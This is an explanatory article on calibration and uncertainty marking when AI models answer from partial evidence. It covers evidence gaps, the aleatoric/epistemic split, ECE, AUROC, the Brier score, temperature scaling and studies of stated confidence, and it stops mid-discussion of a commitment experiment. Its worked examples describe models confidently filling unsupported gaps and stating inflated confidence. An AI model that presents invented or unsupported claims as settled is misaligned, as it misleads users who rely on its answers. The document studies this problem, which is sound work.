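# Calibration, selective prediction and marked uncertainty in AI answers from partial evidence

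## Questions that the available evidence only partly settles

Language models and vision-language models (which take images or video along with text and answer in text) often work from material they are given, such as a help page, a contract, a photograph or a clip. When that material settles only part of what a question asks, the model has partial evidence. Research on how the model should answer in that case draws on calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, and on selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence is high enough. Some newer work tries to mark the doubtful part of an answer and leave the rest unmarked.

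A small pilot test in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses one of the simplest cases of answering from partial evidence. An applicant asks a university's admissions assistant whether an overseas degree qualifies, what English test score the course needs, and whether a 70% average is enough. The assistant's reference material covers the degree and the test but not grades.

Partial evidence can also be visual, as in a photograph of a stained taxi receipt. The company name and date are sharp, but coffee hides one digit of the fare, leaving "£1" and ".50" on either side. The fare must still be one of ten values, from £10.50 to £19.50.

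### How evidence falls short

Evidence can fail to settle a question in at least four ways:

- A part is missing: the admissions material has no entry on grades.
- A part is degraded, by blur, bad light or something lying on top of it: the stain on the receipt.
- The evidence is too coarse: a clinic letter gives the diagnosis as viral hepatitis, and the patient asks whether it is hepatitis B.
- The evidence is truncated: a clip of a football match stops at half-time, and somebody asks for the final score.

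The boundary between degraded and missing evidence is loose, since a digit under a thick enough stain is effectively missing, but the remedies differ. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built partly on photographs that blind people took to ask questions about, separates blurred, occluded and badly lit images from clear images that lack the evidence the question needs. A second, steadier photograph fixes blur but doesn't help if the object in question was never in the frame.

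For text, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some plausible answer exists given the information in the context. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about his weekend train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Nobody needs to know the right answer to apply the definition, and a document with a wrong answer in it still counts as sufficient.

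Joren and colleagues also cut the supplied documents at 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The share of questions with sufficient context was nearly the same at 10,000 and 6,000 tokens and modestly lower at 2,000, so truncation seems to matter mainly when it removes the passage that the question needs.

The definition allows only two labels, sufficient and insufficient, so material that covers two parts of a three-part question is labelled insufficient, just as a blank page would be. Mohammadi cites this limitation as the reason for scoring each part separately.

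### What the evidence settles and what the model knows

A model may answer a question wrongly or doubtfully because the evidence doesn't settle it, or because training didn't leave the answer recoverable from the model's parameters. People easily confuse these two problems because they lead to the same kinds of answers. The first depends only on the question and the evidence, so a person can check for it without running any model, whereas the second depends on the model.

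A question can remain open even when a model has all the relevant facts. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. A model could have every national release date in its parameters and still be unable to tell which one the user wants. Kirchhof and colleagues cite earlier work that found ambiguities of this sort in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and they argue that more training cannot remove the problem because the user left out the missing information. Joren and colleagues found the reverse problem, with models giving wrong answers to a non-trivial share of questions whose context was sufficient.

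*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) uses a minimal case of unsettled evidence. Each task is a small table of five candidates with one relevant value not supplied, and the instructions state that "not supplied" means unknown, not false. The table has two possible completions. In one of them, the missing value means that no candidate is uniquely qualified, so the correct final answer is "not established". The model cannot work out which completion applies by reasoning more about the visible table, so it has to use the single lookup that the task allows.

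A third situation, in which the model has learned something in training that the evidence does not contain, causes more trouble than either of these. The admissions assistant's training data may have included a web page, possibly three years old, that gave the university's grade requirement. If the assistant then writes that 70% is enough, the claim may well be true, but it is still unsupported by the supplied material.

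Researchers disagree about how to treat such claims. Mohammadi counts an added claim as an error even when it is true, because in immigration or admissions advice a confident figure from training can be out of date or wrong for the person asking. Joren and colleagues instead want the model to answer whenever the context and its own knowledge together suffice. In their results, the leading models of 2024 answered correctly between 35% and 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, and a strict rule would discard such answers. Memory does not explain all of them, since some remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without documents. A remembered fact is useful for a question about a film but risky for one about a rule that changes every year, especially if the reader takes it for part of the reference material.

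The disagreement hardly arises for the taxi receipt, because no training text contains the hidden digit. At most, a model can draw on what taxi fares usually look like.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning has a standard distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate it by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word, while nothing would remove the doubt about the coin. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore usually described as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible.

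It is unclear whether uncertainty about the stained digit is aleatoric or epistemic. It sounds aleatoric because even a perfect reader could not choose among the several digits that fit the photograph. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for classifiers, gives a rule of thumb that supports this reading. Under that rule, collecting more samples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each sample reduces aleatoric uncertainty, and a clean scan of the receipt is in effect an extra feature. But the digit isn't random. The taxi's printer fixed it, and the driver's copy would show it, just as the dictionary does for "kichwa", so the uncertainty also sounds epistemic. However, the usual way to reduce epistemic uncertainty is to add training data, and a million other receipts would not reveal the fare on this one.

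Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, turns this puzzle into a proof. The field commonly measures the two kinds by splitting the total uncertainty about an outcome Y, given training data D, as

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

Here J is a fact the learner doesn't know, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possibilities are. The term H(Y | J, D) is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew J. The term I(J; Y | D) is the epistemic part, the uncertainty that knowing J would remove.

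Suppose J is the result of one fair coin flip. All the training examples come from a region X = 0, where the labels are other coin flips unrelated to J. In another region, X = 1, the label equals J, and the question is about that label. Someone who knew J would be certain of the answer, so the aleatoric part of the uncertainty is zero and the epistemic part is one bit. More examples from X = 0 would never reduce that bit, but a single observation at X = 1 would remove it. The uncertainty is therefore epistemic according to the measure, but not according to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as what more training data removes. Young proposes a third class, "mechanism-reducible" uncertainty, which only data from somewhere else can remove.

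That is the best available description of the missing digit. If all ten digits are equally likely, the uncertainty about the fare is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Other receipts might shift the odds a little, and checking the driver's copy would remove the uncertainty. The comparison with Young's paper is an analogy, since the paper is a single-author preprint and its learner is deliberately simplified.

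Others had already found the two-way split unstable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves write that either kind of uncertainty can turn into the other when the setting changes. Kirchhof and colleagues add that a chatbot can change the setting mid-conversation, for example by asking for a second photograph, so its uncertainty is reducible until it stops asking. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two supposedly distinct quantities had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also finds the two categories insufficient on their own.

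*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) keeps the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for vision-language models. It treats ambiguity in the input as aleatoric and the spread among repeated answers as epistemic, and reports that combining the two improves predictions of correctness. By these definitions, the stained digit would be aleatoric. That may be a good way to build a score, but it does not help the person holding the receipt decide what to do next. For partial evidence, it seems more useful to ask which observation would settle the matter and who could make it.

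### Four ways to respond

Suppose the admissions material states that the university accepts the applicant's overseas degree and that the course requires 6.5 in the English test. A model can complete the answer confidently:

> "Yes, your degree qualifies. You need 6.5 in the English test. An average of 70% is enough."

It can put a general hedge over the whole answer:

> "Your degree should qualify, you will probably need around 6.5 in the English test, and 70% is likely to be enough, but requirements vary, so please check with the university."

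It can abstain, which means declining the question as a whole:

> "I'm sorry, I don't have enough information to answer your question."

Or it can use localised uncertainty marking, and flag only the part in doubt:

> "Yes, your degree qualifies, and you need 6.5 in the English test. My material doesn't cover grades, so I can't tell you whether 70% is enough, but the admissions office can."

For the receipt, the same four answers would be "£14.50", "roughly £14.50, though the photo isn't perfect", "I can't read this receipt", and "£1?.50, with the second digit under a stain".

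The confident version combines two supported sentences with an invented one and does not show which is invented. The general hedge looks more careful, but it casts doubt on the degree and the test score, which the material settles, and it still implies that 70% will probably be enough. Under Mohammadi's scoring rules, a hedged claim still counts as a claim. Abstention withholds two answers that the applicant could have had. Localised marking avoids these problems only if it marks the unsupported part.

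A model could also ask the user a question, and Kirchhof and colleagues would like models to do so more often. This helps when the user has the missing information, as with the Harry Potter film. It does not help the applicant, who does not know the grade requirement.

### Why fluent text appears either way

A language model writes by repeating one step. It takes all the text so far (the instructions, the reference material, the question and whatever it has already written), computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and adds one token, usually a likely one. Then it repeats the step on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to an input x is the product of these steps:

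p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A vision-language model does the same with an image in front of the text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a connector projects them into the space where the model represents words, and the language model continues from there.

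This loop doesn't require the evidence to support the next token. After "The fare was £1", the next token is by far most likely to be a digit, whether or not the photograph is stained. The user reads "£14.50" in both cases, even though the model might give the digit 4 a probability of 0.99 with a clean photograph and only 0.2, slightly ahead of several other digits, with a stained one.

Errors of this sort are hard to spot because they look right. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, compared vision-language models with traditional character recognisers on printed Greek and Arabic editions, and found that the vision-language models' wrong words were more often real words. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), on historical Uruguayan documents, describes how the linguistic context that helps a model on clean modern pages can mislead it on badly damaged ones.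 *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) reports the same over-reliance on linguistic expectation in degraded documents.

A model's expectation can override even evidence that is plainly visible. Lee and colleagues printed scrambled words legibly and asked models to transcribe them. Where the page had "prbolem", a model would often return "problem". This failure differs from filling a gap because nothing was hidden, and its frequency varies widely between models. On scrambled English words, Gemini-3-Flash restored the original spelling 0% of the time, while olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for reading documents, did so 59% of the time. The design alone therefore does not account for this behaviour. A model will also generate an admission of ignorance when training or instructions make that the likely continuation. The two models in Mohammadi's study filled most gaps by default, but almost none after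 a one-sentence instruction to keep to the material was added.

The printed answer does not show how the model spread probability over the possible digits, but software with access to the model's token probabilities can recover this, and it could help decide where to mark uncertainty. A known weakness, which Zhang and Carlone point out, is that invented answers can also have high token probabilities. Karamolegkou and colleagues computed the probabilities with and without the image to find out where they come from. Fluent but wrong Greek words depended on the image less than ordinary misreadings did in olmOCR-2-7B, but more in Qwen3-VL-8B. A high probability can thus come from the page or from common patterns in the language, and the two cannot be distinguished by the probability alone.

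This leaves two independent questions. When is it better for the reader if an answer marks its doubtful part instead of filling it in confidently? And can a model's token probabilities or stated confidence reliably identify which parts to mark?

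## What calibration means and how it is measured

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

If a model is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used this definition for image and document classifiers, and researchers now also apply it to language models.

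The confidence c can be a number that the model generates as text or one that software computes from the token probabilities. The second option needs a correction for length, because the probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 in this example.

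Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer with a confidence of 0.7 is either right or wrong, so its confidence is off by 0.3 or 0.7. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.7 and seven are right, their confidence matches their accuracy exactly.

The definition above also covers only the answer the model gave. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, contrasts it with a stricter version in which the probabilities of all the possible answers must be right together. With the stained receipt, a model could be calibrated on the fares it writes down and still be badly wrong about how likely the other nine are. Somebody who wants to know which fares remain possible needs those probabilities too. Some systems report only the top probability, though, so only the weaker version can be checked for them.

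### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Two answers rarely have exactly the same computed confidence, so researchers usually group answers into confidence bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

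Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 60 of them, and 48 of those are right, which is 80%. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 40, and 26 of those are right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

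ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but ECE doesn't show the direction because it uses absolute values.

Some of that 0.08 may be due to chance. A perfectly calibrated model would get 24 of the 40 answers at 0.6 right on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so chance could easily explain 26. At 0.9, it would get 54 of 60 right on average, with a standard deviation of a little over two, so chance is a much less plausible explanation for 48. Chance gaps in either direction add to ECE, so a small test set tends to give a higher value than a large one for the same model. Lane lists this among seven drawbacks of ECE because it makes results from test sets of different sizes hard to compare.

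### Calibration without discrimination

The model in the example got 74 of its 100 answers right. A second model that gave the same answers, each with a confidence of 0.74, would have a perfect ECE of 0. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check, because the 26 wrong answers would have the same confidence as the 74 right ones.

What the second model lacks is discrimination, and the usual measure of that is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a plot, but the number has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

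AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

For the second model, which is perfectly calibrated, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The first model has 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. In 672 of them the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6, and another 940 are ties. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.59, which is not good but is better than the second model's.

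A model can also rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it attached 0.99 to each of the 74 right answers and 0.98 to each of the 26 wrong ones, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but its ECE with ten equal bins would be about 0.25. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show that they are all too high.

Tao and colleagues tested 80 language models and found that good calibration does not necessarily go with good ranking of errors. A system that answers only above a confidence threshold relies on the ranking, while a person who acts on an answer marked "80% sure" relies on the calibration.

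### How pooling can hide the effect of partial evidence

A test that mixes fully and partially settled questions can make a model look calibrated when it is calibrated on neither kind. Suppose a model answers 50 questions from full evidence and 50 from partial evidence, with a confidence of 0.8 every time:

| Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 0.80 | 47 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.14 (underconfident) |
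| Partial evidence | 0.80 | 33 of 50 | 0.66 | 0.14 (overconfident) |
| All | 0.80 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0 |

The overall ECE is 0 even though the confidence is 14 points off in each group. Someone who relies on the 0.8 for a partly hidden receipt expects to be wrong one time in five but will be wrong about one time in three. Changing the bins can't reveal the problem, because all 100 answers have the same confidence and land in the same bin. The tester can find it only by recording how much of each question the evidence settled and computing the calibration error for each group separately.

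Lane describes a variant of the reliability diagram meant to reveal this sort of cancellation. It splits each bin into two groups of inputs whose accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots both. The method requires access to features of the inputs and is not commonly used.

The numbers in the table are invented, but calibration does differ between kinds of input in practice. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that two language models were both substantially worse calibrated in other languages than in English, a difference that a single figure pooled across languages would have hidden.

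### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

A scoring rule gives each answer a penalty that depends on its confidence and on whether it turned out right. The rule is proper if, on average, nobody can lower the penalty by reporting anything other than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report makes the average penalty worse. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which came from weather forecasting. For one answer it is

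(c − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a test is the average over all answers, and lower is better.

To see why honesty pays, suppose the true probability of being right is p and the model reports c. The expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c = p. If p = 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

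The plain distance |c − y| is not a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so a model trained or selected on that score would learn to exaggerate. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, since the model that always gives 0.74 gets a perfect ECE even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

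Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into the same kinds of terms. For the Brier score, if accuracy at confidence c_k is a_k and overall accuracy is a, the split is

Brier = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − a_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(a_k − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration term, which Bröcker calls reliability. It is zero for a calibrated model, and larger values are worse. The second term, resolution, measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The last term depends only on how often the answers are right.

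The table applies this to the same 100 answers with three sets of confidences. The last row replaces each confidence from the first row with the accuracy in its bin.

| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.0070 | 0.0054 | 0.1940 |
| 0.74 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 |
| 0.8 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.0054 | 0.1870 |

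The uninformative model scores slightly better than the first one because the first model loses more through miscalibration than it gains from partly separating weaker answers from stronger ones. The total can therefore mislead when read without its separate terms. The last row has the best score because it keeps the first model's ranking and removes its calibration error.

In the pooled example, a model that reports 0.8 throughout has a Brier score of 0.16 and zero resolution. If it instead reported 0.94 for full evidence and 0.66 for partial evidence, its overall ECE would still be 0, but its Brier score would fall to about 0.14 and its AUROC would rise from 0.5 to about 0.72. Lowering confidence when evidence is missing can therefore improve a proper score without changing pooled ECE.

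A weakness of the Brier score is that it mixes calibration with accuracy. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at about 42%, but nearly its best Brier score outside English. The paper attributes this to the model's failure on the Chinese task, since low confidence improves the Brier score when most answers are wrong. It advises against interpreting calibration measures where accuracy is no better than chance.

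### Temperature scaling

Miscalibration is often easy to repair after training, at least on familiar input. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard method in 2017. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the conversion:

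probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them apart. Two candidates with logits of 3 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05 at T = 1, and about 0.82 and 0.18 at T = 2. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change. An engineer chooses T by finding the value that makes the right answers most probable overall on labelled examples that the model was not trained on.

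Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% for a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Methods with many more parameters often did worse because they overfitted. Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to be more overconfident, but this has not held for language models, where Tao and colleagues found that larger models tend to be better calibrated.

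Guo and colleagues state that the method assumes the examples used to choose T come from the same distribution as the questions the model will later answer. Partial evidence can easily violate this assumption. In the pooled example, suppose the engineer chose T using only questions with full evidence. The model's confidence there was 0.8 and it was right 94% of the time, so the correction would raise 0.8 to 0.94, which takes a T of about 0.5 when there are two candidate answers. On the questions with partial evidence, where the model is right 66% of the time, the same correction doubles the error from 14 points to 28. Choosing T on the mixed set would not help, because 0.8 already matches the model's accuracy on that set and T would stay at 1.

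That failure is calculated rather than measured, and how badly a real model does depends on how its confidence responds to missing evidence. If its confidence already falls by the right amount, it needs no correction. Otherwise, one remedy is a separate correction for each kind of input. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted one temperature per category of test item and reduced the average ECE within categories from 0.143 to 0.073. With partial evidence, though, most of the problem is recognising which questions the evidence doesn't settle, which the system would have to do before it could apply the right correction.

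### Objections to ECE

The most common complaint about ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If the two groups in the first worked example shared a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.78 against an accuracy of 0.74, and ECE would drop from 0.08 to 0.04 with no change in the model. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) show that 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, produce very different reliability diagrams with 9, 10 or 11 bins.

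The choice of bins especially affects ECE for stated confidence, because models mostly state a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's confidences on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, cluster at values such as 90, 95 and 100. Slightly shifting a bin's boundary can then move many answers into another bin at once, and ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins.

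The choice of bins seems to matter less for comparisons than for absolute values. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, ECE before correction ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules, but the ranking of the three methods tested never changed. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), on models that label every pixel of an image, also found that the ranking of methods was stable across bin counts. Finding that one method has half the ECE of another on the same test is therefore more informative than an ECE of 0.14 alone.

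Dimitriadis and colleagues propose deriving the bins from the data. Their method sorts the forecasts by confidence and assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Wherever accuracy does fall in the data, the method merges neighbouring groups until the dip disappears, and the remaining groups become the bins. This avoids an arbitrary choice of bins, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without assuming something about the model's calibration curve.

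ECE does not measure whether a model gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and better bins would not change that. The problem is worst for the most accurate models. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), uniformly high confidence can then produce a deceptively low ECE. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of only 0.02, but its confidence does not help identify the 3% of answers that are wrong.

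### Confidence that shifts with the wording

Even a confidence score with good calibration and good ranking can depend on things that should not matter. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of obtaining a confidence score on nine language models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. It used ten rewordings of the instruction to answer and seven of the request for confidence. Some requests were for a percentage instead of a number from 0 to 10, or for "certainty" instead of "probability".

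Stated confidence varied the most across wordings, with an average standard deviation of about 0.10. For one GPT-4o answer, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. It was the best method on average at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but it also varied with wording. On OLMo-2-32B, it had the lowest ECE of the five methods, 0.083, but also the largest shifts, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A low ECE under one wording therefore does not guarantee that an individual answer would get a similar confidence under another.

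However, better-calibrated methods tended to be steadier. The two methods with the best average calibration gave nearly the same confidences when the wording changed. One was a small separate classifier trained to predict whether an answer is right, and the other was Platt scaling, a two-parameter relative of temperature scaling. But when a model gave several answers with different meanings to the same question, both methods assigned them such similar confidences that random numbers separated them better.

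Xia and colleagues simulated a confidence score that depended only on each question's difficulty and ignored the answer. It still performed well, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because hard questions produce more wrong answers. On the stained receipt, such a score could correctly be equally low for "£14.50" and "£17.50", since the photograph supports both readings equally. With a clean photograph, it would be high for both, although only one of them can be right.

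## Whether stated confidence tracks a model's errors

An engineer who wants a confidence score for a model's answer can get one from four main sources:

- Token probability: software reads how probable the model made the tokens of its answer or, in a multiple-choice test, the letter of the chosen option.
- A stated number: the prompt asks for a confidence along with the answer, such as a percentage or a score from 0 to 10.
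- Hedging words: the answer contains "probably" or "might", and a person, a second model or a lookup table turns the words into a number.
- Agreement between repeated samples: the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the score is the share of answers that match the most common one.

Token probability requires access to the model's output distribution, which many commercial services withhold. Agreement between sampled answers can be measured for any model, but ten samples take about ten times as much compute as one. P(True), described above, combines the model's judgement of its own answer with a token probability.

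Simple agreement breaks down when the same answer can come in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), groups the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The probability of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

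p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log₂ p(c | x)

Suppose a model reads the fare on the stained receipt five times and answers "£14.50" twice, "14.50 pounds", "fourteen pounds fifty" and "£17.50". With each answer weighted equally, the entropy over the four different strings is about 1.9 bits, which makes the model look very unsure of the fare. The entropy over the two meanings, £14.50 and £17.50, is only about 0.7 bits.

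Agreement and semantic entropy measure the model's uncertainty about the question, not about a particular answer, so Tao and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison. These methods also miss errors that the model repeats every time. For example, if a model reading a document always turns "prbolem" into "problem", its samples agree perfectly but are all wrong.

Tao and colleagues compared three measures of confidence that need only one answer from the model: stated numbers, token probabilities, and hedging words scored by a second model. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, hedging words gave the best calibration and discrimination. In small models, some of that advantage is an artefact. These models often ignored the instructions, and the second model scored those responses as highly uncertain. Many of them happened to be wrong.

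### Accuracy and faithfulness

Researchers test a model's stated confidence in two ways that are easy to confuse. Accuracy tests compare it with how often the model's answers are right, using measures such as ECE and AUROC. Faithfulness tests compare it with one of the model's internal signals, usually token probability or semantic entropy.

If a model's answers have a token probability of 0.9 and 60% of them are right, a stated confidence of 0.9 is faithful to the token probability but inaccurate. A stated confidence of 0.6 would match the share of right answers, making it accurate but unfaithful.

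Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs its stated confidence to be accurate. Faithfulness to the model's token probabilities matters because most users never see them. A faithful statement would help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the probabilities themselves separate the two. Otherwise, it just passes on the model's mistake.

### Early results and what changed

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. The stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated and did not rely on token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It also introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer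 being correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then suggested that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, harms calibration. OpenAI reported that the ECE of GPT-4's token probabilities on part of the MMLU exam rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it.

Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the confidence levels that chat models stated were better calibrated than the models' sampled answer probabilities. But Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that stated confidence was mostly too high, and that agreement between samples was a better guide to whether an answer was correct.

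Later studies disagree about the effect of post-training. Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found lower ECE and higher AUROC afterwards for all three of their confidence sources. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence had a higher average ECE in instruction-tuned models (0.287) than in base models (0.191), across the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

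The two studies used different tasks and prompts. Zhang and colleagues also had to show base models two worked examples to get answers in a usable format, while they gave instruction-tuned models the format as an instruction. Post-training covers many procedures, and nothing in these results suggests that they all change calibration in the same direction.

### How closely stated confidence follows token probability

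Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these faithfulness tests, with 30 open-weight models on eight classification tasks and two free-form tasks. Each model gave an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared that rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option in the classification tasks, and with semantic entropy over five samples in the free-form tasks.

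On individual classification questions, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was 0.135, so one accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. When both were averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48. A chart of averages can therefore make a model's stated confidence look faithful to its token probabilities even though it is little help in judging any single answer.

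Much of the problem comes from how few distinct numbers the models use. Smaller base models often stated a confidence of 8 or 10 for every answer. Larger instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities near 1, which left little variation to correlate with stated confidence. More varied stated confidence went with a higher correlation with token probabilities, but also with a larger gap between the two.

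Stated confidence can still be useful if it only ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from gpt-4.1-nano and took a vote. Plain voting was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 raised that to 78.3%.

Changing the prompt mostly changed the level of stated confidence. Criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks placed before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability. Asking the model to report the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference.

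On one task, which asks for the funniest one-letter edit of a name, faithfulness was high, as measured by correlation, but accuracy was fairly low. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both signals may follow how familiar the edited name looks, regardless of which option is right.

Token probability is an imperfect measure of confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows how much it depends on the text that precedes the answer. Across 20 settings, pairing five open models with four question-answering datasets, Kim and Kang held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and computed the probability of the same answer after different preceding texts.

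Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when read after a bare question and 0.76 when read inside the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. This change of context changed which source was better in 8 of the 20 settings by AUROC and in 8 by ECE, counting only changes too large to attribute to sampling noise. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction and little from the position of the answer. Earlier studies may therefore disagree about which source is better partly because they read token probability in different contexts.

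Kim and Kang also put answers they had chosen into the prompt and had the model generate only the confidence. The stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones that other models had given.

### Stated confidence as a sign of commitment

Stated confidence follows token probability only loosely, and Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that it mainly reflects whether the model will stand by its answer. The experiment is modeled on studies in which rats choose between two options and then decide whether to wait for a reward or give up on the trial.

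In the first phase, a model answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates its confidence, either on a scale of ten labelled classes or from 0 to 100. The prompt doesn't mention abstention. In the second phase, the model sees its own answer and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user receives it, or abstains, in which case the user receives "I don't know". Kumaran can then test whether each confidence signal better predicts that the answer was right or that the model would commit to it.

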